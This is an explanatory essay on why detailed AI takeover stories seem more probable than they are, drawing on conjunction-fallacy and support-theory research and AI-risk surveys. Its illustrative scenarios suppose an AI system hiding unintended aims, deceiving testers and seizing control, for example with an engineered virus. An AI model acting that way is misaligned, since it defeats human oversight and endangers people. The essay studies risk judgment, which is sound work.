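# How detailed AI takeover stories and framings of a pause affect judgments of risk

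## What a takeover scenario claims, and why added detail lowers its probability

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humans die out. It has never happened, so people who argue about it have no past cases to count. They rely on abstract arguments about how very capable AI systems would behave, and on scenarios, which are step-by-step stories of one way the future could go. A typical takeover scenario opens at an AI company much like today's. The company builds a system that does research better than its own staff, the system turns out to have aims that nobody intended, and the story continues until humans can no longer stop it.

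These stories now reach a wide public. In September 2026, the news site Axios published *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) for its general readers. Two months later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems.

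A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual experts' credences in AI catastrophe, which range from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety who attended a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

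The summit figure of 34% is the mean of answers that ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. People who think the danger is small rarely go to a summit about it, so the sample leans towards worry. AI researchers at large gave lower answers to a similar question in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The summit's respondents also differed over what they were estimating. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The organisers' question named no cause, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would also have counted.

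### The arithmetic of a story

A story about the future comes true only if everything in it happens. Each separate claim that has to be true is a conjunct, and the conjunction rule limits what an author can gain by adding one:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

"A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a 2007 essay by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this by counting people. Among 100,000 people who all fit the same description, the accountants who play jazz cannot outnumber the jazz players, because each of them is also a jazz player. Likewise, among 100,000 imagined futures, those in which AI systems take over by means of an engineered virus cannot outnumber those in which AI systems take over by any means.

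How much a new conjunct costs depends on how likely it is once the earlier ones have happened. The chain rule gives the exact price:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The word "given" matters because the probability that two claims are both true depends on how they are related. If each has a 50% chance, their joint probability can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. It is 0% if they can't both be true, 25% if they are independent, and 50% if each is true whenever the other is. An author who multiplies the stand-alone probabilities assumes the claims are independent, often without noticing.

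Here is a short takeover story with invented numbers. Each percentage in the middle column is the chance of that row's event if everything in the rows above has already happened.

| Claim added to the story | Probability, given the earlier claims | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company automates its own research by 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| The resulting system hides aims that its makers did not intend | 40% | 20% |
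| The system takes control before anyone stops it | 25% | 5% |
| It does so with an engineered virus | 20% | 1% |
| The virus spreads in the summer of 2031 | 10% | 0.1% |

The last two rows, the virus and the summer, lower the story's probability by a factor of fifty but don't support its conclusion, because the AI system has already taken control by the third row. They only specify which takeover the story describes, and an author could cut them without weakening the warning. Much of the detail in published scenarios is of this kind, such as names, months, and the mood in the president's office.

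A long story can be improbable even when each step is likely. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). At 80% per step, it has an 11% chance. For the story to be as likely as not, each step needs a probability of about 93%, which is more than most people would claim for any statement about AI company politics three years out. But ten steps at 99% each still give a 90% chance, and adding a detail that had to be true anyway doesn't lower the probability. A story is never more probable than its least probable step, so that step's probability sets an upper limit.

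The most likely story can still be a poor picture of what will happen, because the real future will contain surprises and a story without any is unrealistic in that respect. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes this point about AI 2027, a well-known takeover scenario from 2025. The institute thinks the plot runs too smoothly. A war or a sudden law would make it more realistic in kind but less likely, because that particular war or law probably won't occur. The institute adds that surprises can slow events down more than they can speed them up. So the single most likely story could have humans losing control at the end of 2027 while the median story puts the loss around 2030 or 2031. A reader who treats the most likely story as a forecast of the date will expect the loss of control too early.

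### Three probabilities that readers confuse

A forecaster who accepts every number in the table, including the final 0.1%, can still consistently put the chance of AI takeover at 20%. The other 19.9 percentage points cover takeovers that happen differently, such as those where another company builds the system, the date is later, no virus appears, or humans lose control over decades with no dramatic moment. Two hundred mutually exclusive stories at 0.1% each would add up to 20%. On these numbers, if a takeover does happen, the chance that it happens exactly as the table describes is one in two hundred. The conjunction rule forbids the reverse, which would be giving the story a probability of 20% and takeover 0.1%.

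Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares rely on this gap between a path and its destination. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a takeover story about an AI called Sable. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they write that the story is not a prediction, because each choice they made may seem plausible in isolation, but a few choices are enough to make the particular path very unlikely. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, also on the website, they sketch other openings. AI progress might stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm. Or it might never jump, and AI systems would spread through the economy while humans patched each problem, until one day the systems could cut humans out. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nearly all such paths end in the same place, and that this makes the end predictable even though the path is not. That belief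 is the contested part of their argument, and the arithmetic is consistent with it but doesn't support it.

People also mix in a third number, the probability of takeover under stated conditions. Suppose the same forecaster puts takeover at 30% if a company automates its research by 2030 and at 10% if none does. The table gives a 50% chance that a company does, so the overall probability is half of 30% plus half of 10%, which is 20%. The forecaster can consistently give 0.1% for this exact story, 20% for takeover by any path, and 30% for takeover if research is automated early, though without labels these would look like estimates from three people who disagree.

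Probabilities that assume different scenarios can differ widely. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This differs from takeover, since an AI system could kill that many people without gaining control, or gain control without killing. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. An expert's overall estimate also depends on how likely rapid progress is. Someone who considered only these two scenarios and gave rapid progress a one in four chance would arrive at an overall estimate of 4%.

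The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional. A reader could accept it in full and still think extinction unlikely, because they expect that nobody will build such an AI or that governments will stop anyone who tries. Conditions also matter when deciding what to do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change that probability. Judging a pause, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in the development of the most capable AI systems, requires separate estimates of the chance of takeover with the pause and without it, which a single overall figure combines.

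A small change of wording can change which probability is being estimated. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, fairly objected that no data support such numbers, but she restated the estimate as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. Extinction by 2030 is one way extinction could happen within the decade, so by the conjunction rule it can't be more likely, and a person could easily accept the original estimate and reject the restated one.

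### Why neither a low number nor a good story settles the matter

The probability of a takeover story is a lower bound on the probability of takeover, because every future that matches the story includes a takeover. The total can be much higher, so showing that one scenario is wildly improbable is a weak objection to the forecast. If a critic proves that the virus in the table could never work, the forecaster's probability of takeover falls from 20% to 19.9%, or somewhat more, since other stories that use the same virus are also ruled out. To lower the total a lot, a critic has to attack an assumption that most of the stories share. Suppose every route to takeover needs AI systems that can carry out long plans against human opposition. If the critic shows that such systems are half as likely as the forecaster assumed, the 20% falls to 10%, provided the rest of the forecaster's reasoning stays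 the same.

A persuasive story can seem more probable than it is. If a story has ten steps and a reader gives each one about an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the whole story has a probability of about 11%. People tend to give the whole a higher probability than that, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Even the 11% is justified only if the reader has good grounds for each 80% estimate, and a smooth plot does not provide them. A capable author could write an equally smooth story in which engineers catch the AI's hidden aims in testing and the century goes well. The same reader may find both stories convincing, but they exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%.

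An improbable scenario may still deserve a plan. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with the contingencies that defence planners study, such as a war over Taiwan. Without waiting for agreement on the odds, planners pick plausible, consequential scenarios that they are badly prepared for. This is a sensible way to use stories, but it requires a good range of them. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a remedy for one bad future can contribute to another. Restricting access to powerful AI may help against some dangers, but countering the danger that a few people gather too much power may require spreading access more widely. Preparing only for the most gripping story could therefore make a less gripping one more likely.

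### How the warning reached takeover stories

The worry about detail entered AI debates from within the community that takes AI risk most seriously, and it was first raised against optimism. In *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2006) applied the conjunction rule to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. He wrote that AI built by any method at all has to be likelier than AI built by reverse-engineering the human brain. His largest criticism of the book was that it contained far too many details to be true. He also made a concession that later users of the argument have tended to forget. He said that to justify the criticism he ought to pick a particular detail and argue at length that it was wrong, because otherwise one could say the same of a detailed physics textbook.

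The best-known version is his September 2007 essay *Burdensome Details*, which imagines futurists "spinning unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories" and asks readers to feel each added detail as a weight. He suggests converting each claim's probability into bits, where each bit halves the probability, and adding them up. A claim with one chance in two is 1 bit and a claim with one chance in sixteen is 4, so the two together are 5 bits, or one chance in 32. (This assumes the claims are independent. If they aren't, the second probability has to be conditional on the first claim being true.) He wants to break the habit of averaging probabilities, which makes a likely detail seem to compensate for an unlikely one.

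The essay also describes how evidence for one part of a story can seem to support the rest. Yudkowsky recalls talking to someone who had fallen for a theory in which universes replicate through black holes and have evolved to make advanced civilisations manufacture them. Evidence that universes replicate would support only that claim, not the one about civilisations. He advises examining each detail separately and asking how anyone knows it. For example, if a story has China refuse an arms-control agreement and set off a nanotechnology arms race, he asks why the story specifies China.

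*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in an academic volume on global catastrophes, applied the point to policy and to reassurance. Yudkowsky wrote that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological war started by China than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from any source, although the vaguer defence is more useful. A reassuring story is also a conjunction. Suppose someone says that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, and that the failure of any one of them could be fatal. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is 59%. In his account, human extinction in the next century is instead a disjunctive event, meaning that any of several causes could bring it about, including ones nobody has foreseen. He called this an "awkward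 and unpoetic-sounding prophecy", which helps explain why writers prefer to tell one story at a time.

Probably the best defence of detailed scenarios comes from a commenter under *Burdensome Details*, who argued that their authors usually mean that something like the story will happen, not that it will happen exactly as told. *Frankenstein* had approximately no chance of coming true as written, but it still conveys the danger of reckless experiments better than an abstract warning would. The same commenter recognised that some readers mistake the fictional details for the substance of the claim. On this reading, a takeover scenario makes a loose claim about a range of similar futures, but few scenario authors say how wide that range is. Critics are right to ask, because an author who leaves it open can fall back on "something like this" whenever a detail proves wrong.

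Critics later applied this argument to takeover stories themselves. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus invoked the same psychology of vivid detail and multiplied eight supposedly independent steps at 5% each to get a chance "indistinguishable from zero". Whether or not 5% is reasonable, the product is the probability of one exact story, in which human-like pets of the AI systems have replaced humanity within ten years after a bloodless coup. It puts no limit on the probability of takeover by other routes or at later dates, for which Marcus gave no figure. He also granted that he could not promise that human-level AI would stay more than ten years away. His complaint that AI 2027 gave no probabilities for alternative scenarios is stronger, since readers cannot use the story to estimate the risk without them.

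Yudkowsky and Soares themselves acknowledge that added detail makes their story less likely to be true. On the book's website they describe every detail as "an opportunity for that story to be wrong" and call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" than the strange future they expect. They say that the abstract arguments in the first part of the book make the case and that the story only ties those arguments together. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company, dispute that claim in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They write that a book with such a title ought to be full of evidence and is not. Their objection would stand even if the story of Sable had no surplus detail, because it concerns the premises that every version of the story shares.

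## Why detail makes a story feel more likely

People can accept the conjunction rule and still find a detailed story more believable than the bare claim it contains. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s and have found that a story feels more likely when it fits what readers already expect, when it explains what causes its outcome, and when they can picture it easily. A story can also alert readers to a way the outcome could happen that they had overlooked, which may improve their estimate. So readers who consider a takeover more likely after reading a story about one aren't always making a mistake.

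### Resemblance and the Linda problem

The best-known experiment concerns an invented woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

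The two psychologists attributed this to representativeness, the degree to which a case resembles the typical member of a category. Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, so adding feminism to her job makes the statement fit her better, even though it covers fewer women. Some students ranked statements about Linda by resemblance and others ranked them by probability, and the two average rankings were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.98). When the researchers left out the character sketch and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the feminist bank teller as less probable than the bank teller, so people can evidently apply the conjunction rule when they have no sketch to compare the statements with.

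Tversky and Kahneman tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations", which reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. When they reworded the first statement to explicitly include both feminist and non-feminist bank tellers, 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as likelier. Asked which statement they would bet on for a $10 prize, 56% of 60 students chose the feminist bank teller, which could not be the better bet. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did best, with 36% of 64 making the error, but their training helped only when they could compare the two statements directly. When each person saw just one of the two, mixed in with other statements, people with advanced training answered much like beginners.

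Knowing the subject did little to prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank possible symptoms for a series of patients. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% ranked having both the typical and the untypical symptom as more probable than having the untypical one alone. These rates don't measure how often people make the error in ordinary life, since Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce it.

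In a takeover story, any detail that fits the reader's image of the characters plays the same role as Linda's feminism. Someone who thinks technology companies are reckless may find "a company ignores a warning and loses control of its AI" more believable than "a company loses control of its AI," even though the second claim covers every case of the first.

### A cause for the outcome: the Poland forecast

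Students in the main Linda experiments saw both statements, but people who read a forecast usually see only one version. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman therefore divided 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul into groups that saw different statements. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that year. The average estimate for the invasion and suspension together was more than three times as high as the average for the suspension alone.

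The same pattern appeared in the forecasters' estimates about oil consumption and in 245 students' estimates about a flood. The percentages below are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by multiples.

| Outcome | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
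| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |

Using separate groups rules out one possible misreading. A person who sees both statements might take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", and could then reasonably rate it lower. The forecasters who saw only the suspension had no reason to read it that way. The design is also closer to real life, where people who read a takeover scenario rarely see a less detailed version of it. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that even a sophisticated judge could guard against this error, because that would mean checking each event against every narrower and broader version of it.

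The design also has a limitation, because no single forecaster contradicted themselves. The experiment shows only that at least one group's average was wrong. A commenter under *Conjunction Fallacy* pointed out that this makes the bias difficult to correct, since knowing that the two estimates conflict doesn't tell you which one is off. The mention of an invasion may have made the second group too confident, or the first group may have set their figure too low because they never thought of an invasion.

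Tversky and Kahneman suggest that naming a cause leads people to think about the wrong probability. People naturally ask how likely a break in relations would be if Russia invaded, and the answer may be fairly high. But the joint probability also includes the chance of the invasion. With invented numbers, a 1% chance of invasion and a 30% chance that a break follows give a joint probability of 0.3%. Someone who starts from 30% and adjusts downwards may stop too soon. The gap was smaller for oil, perhaps because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices.

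Two of their other experiments isolate the effect of a causal link. In one, 58% of 115 students said that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. In the other, the two facts were about unrelated men, so that Mr F. had the heart attack and Mr G. was over 55, and only 29% of 90 students made the same error. Each fact on its own was as likely as before, but one man's age doesn't help to explain another man's heart attack.

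In the other experiment, 171 students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might find by how likely it was. When the list said he had killed an employee, 23% ranked this above his being a drug addict. When the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police" was added, 50% did. A motive worked best if it explained the act well, was fairly likely in itself, and was not the first thing people would think of. In many takeover stories, a hidden aim meets all three conditions. Readers who are told only that "an AI system seizes control" wonder why it would. A page about the system's training gives them a reason, but that reason applies to only some of the ways control could be lost.

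### Imagining and explaining

Picturing an event can make it seem more likely, even though it provides no evidence that the event will happen. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine one of the candidates winning. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his chances were better than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Earlier researchers had thought the effect came from building a causal account, so Carroll also had some students explain the imagined result, but this did not increase the effect.

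The effect was less consistent in Carroll's second experiment, in which 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. Carroll's interpretation was that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic.

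If the ease of picturing an event affects how likely it seems, an event that people struggle to picture should seem less likely after they try. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 article) tested this with an invented illness. The illness seemed more likely to students who imagined catching it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and less likely to those who tried to imagine obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver.

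How easily people remember things can also affect how large a risk seems. According to Schwarz (2005), people who recall many of their own risky behaviors may rate their risk lower than people who recall only a few. Recalling many is hard, and they take the difficulty as a sign that the risk is small.

The kind of detail matters as well as the amount. Most readers can picture an AI system that sends emails, hires contractors and shuts down a power grid, but would struggle to picture one whose aims drift over thousands of rounds of training. A long technical account of that drift might make takeover seem less likely to them. How easily readers can picture a takeover is weak evidence about the real risk, because a likely event can be hard to imagine.

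Derek Koehler's review of this research, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), explains why the effect outlasts the exercise. To imagine or explain an event, people temporarily assume that it is true and look for ways it could account for what they know. This changes how they see the problem, weigh evidence and search for further information. Other possibilities seem less likely because people haven't examined them as carefully. On this account, any task that makes people treat a claim as true can raise their confidence in it, and reading a long story about AI takeover seems to do this.

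In later work, Tešić and Hahn report that studies consistently find that explaining an event raises confidence in it. But the effect is not equal for everyone. In a study of COVID-19, participants rated the risk of 15 activities, such as picking up takeaway food or going to a party. Some of them then chose four people they might invite to dinner and vividly imagined an infection that put a loved one in hospital, according to *Risks real and imagined* (2021). All the participants rated the activities again afterwards, and once more one to three weeks later. *Imagining a personalized scenario selectively increases perceived risk of viral transmission* (Sinclair, Stanley and colleagues, 2021) reports that the exercise raised perceived risk selectively, among older adults.

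Vividness alone has an even less reliable effect. Research on vivid messages had produced conflicting results, and Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, proposed that the effect depends on whether the vivid parts match the message's theme. A frightening scene showing how humans lose control could therefore make a warning more persuasive, while an equally striking scene about the company's glass headquarters might distract from it.

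### Naming the paths

A scenario also tells its readers about a path they may not have considered. Tversky and Koehler's support theory, set out in *Support Theory* (1994), describes what happens when people hear such paths named. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. The formula compares a hypothesis H with its alternative A:

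P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s stands for support, meaning how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. Unpacking a hypothesis means naming the particular ways in which it could be true. The theory assumes that this can raise support and never lowers it:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ)

Suppose "AI takeover" has a support of 2 in someone's mind and "no takeover" has 8, so they judge the probability of takeover to be 2/10, or 20%. If a writer then names several routes to takeover without reporting any new facts, and support for takeover rises to 4, the judgment becomes 4/12, or 33%. A second writer, also without new facts, could name several ways humans keep control, such as a treaty, a technical solution or a long stall in AI progress. If that doubled the support for "no takeover" to 16, the judgment would return to 4/20, or 20%.

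Doctors show the same effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, told 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for two named illnesses and for "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, with three more illnesses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a 50% chance. Doctors with the longer list gave the three added illnesses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. They gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, a 16% chance, compared with 31% from the doctors with the short list.

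In another part of the study, each of 52 expert physicians judged one outcome for a man who had just had a heart attack. The four groups' average estimates were 14% that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave hospital but die within a year, 55% that he would live between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live more than ten years. These add up to 164%, although exactly one of the outcomes had to happen. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. The sum stayed close to 100% when only two outcomes were possible. Medical students put survival in hospital at 78% and death there at 21%. People overestimate a specific outcome when they weigh it against a vague remainder, such as a takeover story against "everything else". Asking about an outcome does not seem to inflate the estimate by itself.

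In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock reports similar sums from scenario exercises with experts. Specialists on Canada, for example, estimated the probabilities of possible futures for Quebec, then worked through detailed scenarios for how each could come about. They raised their estimates for one future after another, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were otherwise his better forecasters, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory. Being open to different possibilities usually helps in forecasting, but here it led the foxes to assign too much probability to too many scenarios.

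Whether a scenario has misled a reader depends on which probability it raised. Suppose a reader puts the chance of takeover at 5% and then reads about a route they hadn't counted. If they give this route a 1% chance, and it doesn't overlap with the others, they should correct their total to 6%. The story has misled them if they now give this one route a 10% chance but still put takeover by any route at 5%, since one route can't be more likely than all routes together. It has probably also misled them if their total jumps to 20% and they can't say what they learned about the remaining routes.

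Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities described at similar levels of detail. For takeover, this means describing how humans might keep control in as much detail as how they might lose it, and checking that the estimates for all the futures add up to 100%. Estimates that pass this check can still be wrong. If they first add up to 200%, halving each one corrects the total, but the stories whose estimates were inflated by detail may still have too large a share.

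Contrary to support theory, naming specific cases can lower a probability estimate, which matters for scenario writers. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) told students about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hated some types of pets. Some students were asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others about "horses or some other types of pets". Across several such items and 162 students, the average estimate was 56.2% when the question named no case, 57.3% when it named a typical one, such as tarantulas, and 44.6% when it named an untypical one, such as horses, although all three versions covered the same possibilities.

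Memorising the untypical word beforehand had no effect, so the case had to be part of the question. The experiment used only a handful of items, but Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that typical cases made no difference and untypical ones lowered the estimate. This is probably because people average the support for the named cases when they should add it. An advocate who illustrates AI takeover with its strangest version may therefore make takeover in general seem less likely.

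Adding probabilities to a list can also reverse its effect. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group also read about seven kinds of flea that could transmit it, and another saw the small probability for each kind, such as 8%. Across their experiments, people judged an outcome less likely when they saw the low probability of each path, even though they also saw the total. Giving a low probability for each route can thus make an alarming list of takeover routes seem reassuring.

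### Absorption in a story

Readers absorbed in a story have little attention left for arguing with it. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, called this absorption "transportation" and measured it with a questionnaire about attention, imagery and feeling. In their best-known experiments, students read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Students who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to the story's implications, for instance about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have, and marked fewer passages as sounding false. Labeling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

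Much of this evidence is correlational. People who already fear psychiatric patients may become more absorbed in such a story, so some of their agreement with it could predate reading it. Still, the finding about fiction is relevant to takeover scenarios, whose authors often say that the plot is only an illustration. An opening disclaimer may have little effect on a reader who then becomes absorbed in the story.

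### Whether people make an error at all

Some psychologists think that participants in the Linda experiment answer a reasonable question, but not the one the researchers intended. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued that "probable" has several ordinary meanings, including "plausible" and "believable", and that a sensible listener picks the one that makes the question worth asking. A listener would assume that Linda's life story was included because it bears on the answer. If the question is which statement is more plausible given that story, the feminist bank teller is a reasonable answer.

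Tversky and Kahneman had considered a version of this objection. They granted that a useful statement has to be informative as well as probably true. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. By that standard, "feminist bank teller" is a good answer if someone asks what Linda is up to these days. But they doubted that a preference for informative answers explained their results, because people made the same error when they chose bets or gave numerical estimates. They also asked 58 students whether a correct argument or an argument from resemblance was more convincing, and 65% chose the argument from resemblance.

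Another reading is that people judge how well the evidence fits the claim instead of how likely the claim is given the evidence. A feminist bank teller would be more likely to match the sketch of Linda than a bank teller in general. Tversky and Kahneman replied that this cannot explain an error they had found in predictions about the tennis champion Björn Borg. They asked 93 people to suppose that he would reach the 1981 Wimbledon final, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. The alternative reading makes no sense here, since nobody would ask how likely Borg was to reach a final given its score. A separate group of 56 people correctly sorted possible match results under each statement, so the wording was clear to them.

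The critics' strongest evidence comes from questions about frequencies. Gigerenzer argued that asking for frequencies can make many such biases "disappear". Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* goes through the dispute point by point. A commenter under *Conjunction Fallacy* cites Gigerenzer's rewording of a problem like Linda's, which asks how many of 200 people who fit the description belong to each category. Only 13% of participants made the error. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that 65% of 147 students made the error when asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, compared with 25% of another 117 when asked how many men out of 100 had. When students also had to estimate how many of the 100 men were over 55, the error rate fell to 11%.

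The two camps disagreed about the reason for the drop. Gigerenzer and Hertwig thought that "how many" has one clear meaning and "probable" does not. The other camp thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001) reports experiments that Hertwig and Kahneman ran together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Asking for frequencies did not reliably remove the error. The results varied with the wording of the combined category and the other items on the list, and the two men still interpreted them differently. Whichever explanation is right, a reader of a takeover story can still use the method by estimating how many of 1,000 imagined futures include each event, starting with the broader event.

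Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008) propose in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* that people confuse how probable a claim is with how much the evidence raises its probability. The two measures can rank claims differently. In an invented example, 1% of all women are bank tellers and 0.2% are feminist bank tellers, while among women who match Linda's description the figures are 0.8% and 0.6%. The description lowers the probability of "bank teller" and triples that of "feminist bank teller", but "bank teller" is still more probable.

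Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) later separated these two quantities in an experiment. They described someone with a degree in violin performance and asked about two combinations: an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, and an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Owning an umbrella is more probable, but the degree is evidence for giving music lessons. People were more likely to make the error with the music lessons, as the proposal predicts. This also fits Kahneman's later view, in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, that people often replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing.

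On this account, a reader who feels that news "fits" a takeover story is partly right. News that an AI system has deceived its testers may triple the probability of a story built on deception, while raising the probability of takeover by any route by a much smaller proportion. The reader goes wrong only if they treat the strength of the fit as the story's probability, which may have risen from 0.1% to 0.3%.

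Repeated experiments confirm the error, but its size depends heavily on the conditions. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010) repeated the Linda problem and offered some participants a small payment for the right answer. A much smaller share made the error than in 1983, and the share fell further when participants could discuss the question in pairs, and again in groups of three. The paper concludes that the error may matter less in real economic decisions than its fame suggests. However, its participants could compare both statements, while someone who reads a single takeover scenario has no shorter version to compare it with. The professional forecasters in the Poland experiment had none either, so that experiment is a better guide to how such a reader will judge the scenario.

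## What experiments and surveys about AI risk have measured

The experiments on Linda and Poland were not about AI, and nobody seems to have repeated them with a takeover story. Several surveys and experiments have covered AI risk, but most were designed for other purposes. Some asked people for a probability, while others asked how concerned they were or how far they agreed with a statement. These answers can change independently. A story may leave someone more worried because takeover now seems worse to them, without changing how likely they think it is.

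### Naming a cause

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), it received answers from 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, about 15% of those it contacted. One question asked for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Each researcher saw one of three versions, chosen at random. The first gave the cause as "future AI advances" and the second as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a 100-year time limit to the first.

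| Cause in the question | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI systems is only one way that AI could ruin humanity's future. People could also do it deliberately, for example by using an obedient AI to design a weapon. A consistent person therefore can't give "inability to control" a higher probability than "future AI advances". If every researcher were consistent, the share giving at least any given probability to the narrower claim could not exceed the share giving at least that probability to the broader one, so the narrower claim could not have the higher median.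 In both years, its median was twice as high. The two groups' answers together break the conjunction rule, although no single researcher broke it, because nobody answered both versions.

Different people answered each version, so one group may have included more worried people by chance. In 2023 the two means differed by 3.2 percentage points. Calculated roughly from the published spreads, that is about 2.7 times the standard error, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance alone. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would occur in fewer than one survey in a hundred. The 2022 gap was wider, at 4.8 points, but with so few respondents, chance could more easily have produced it.

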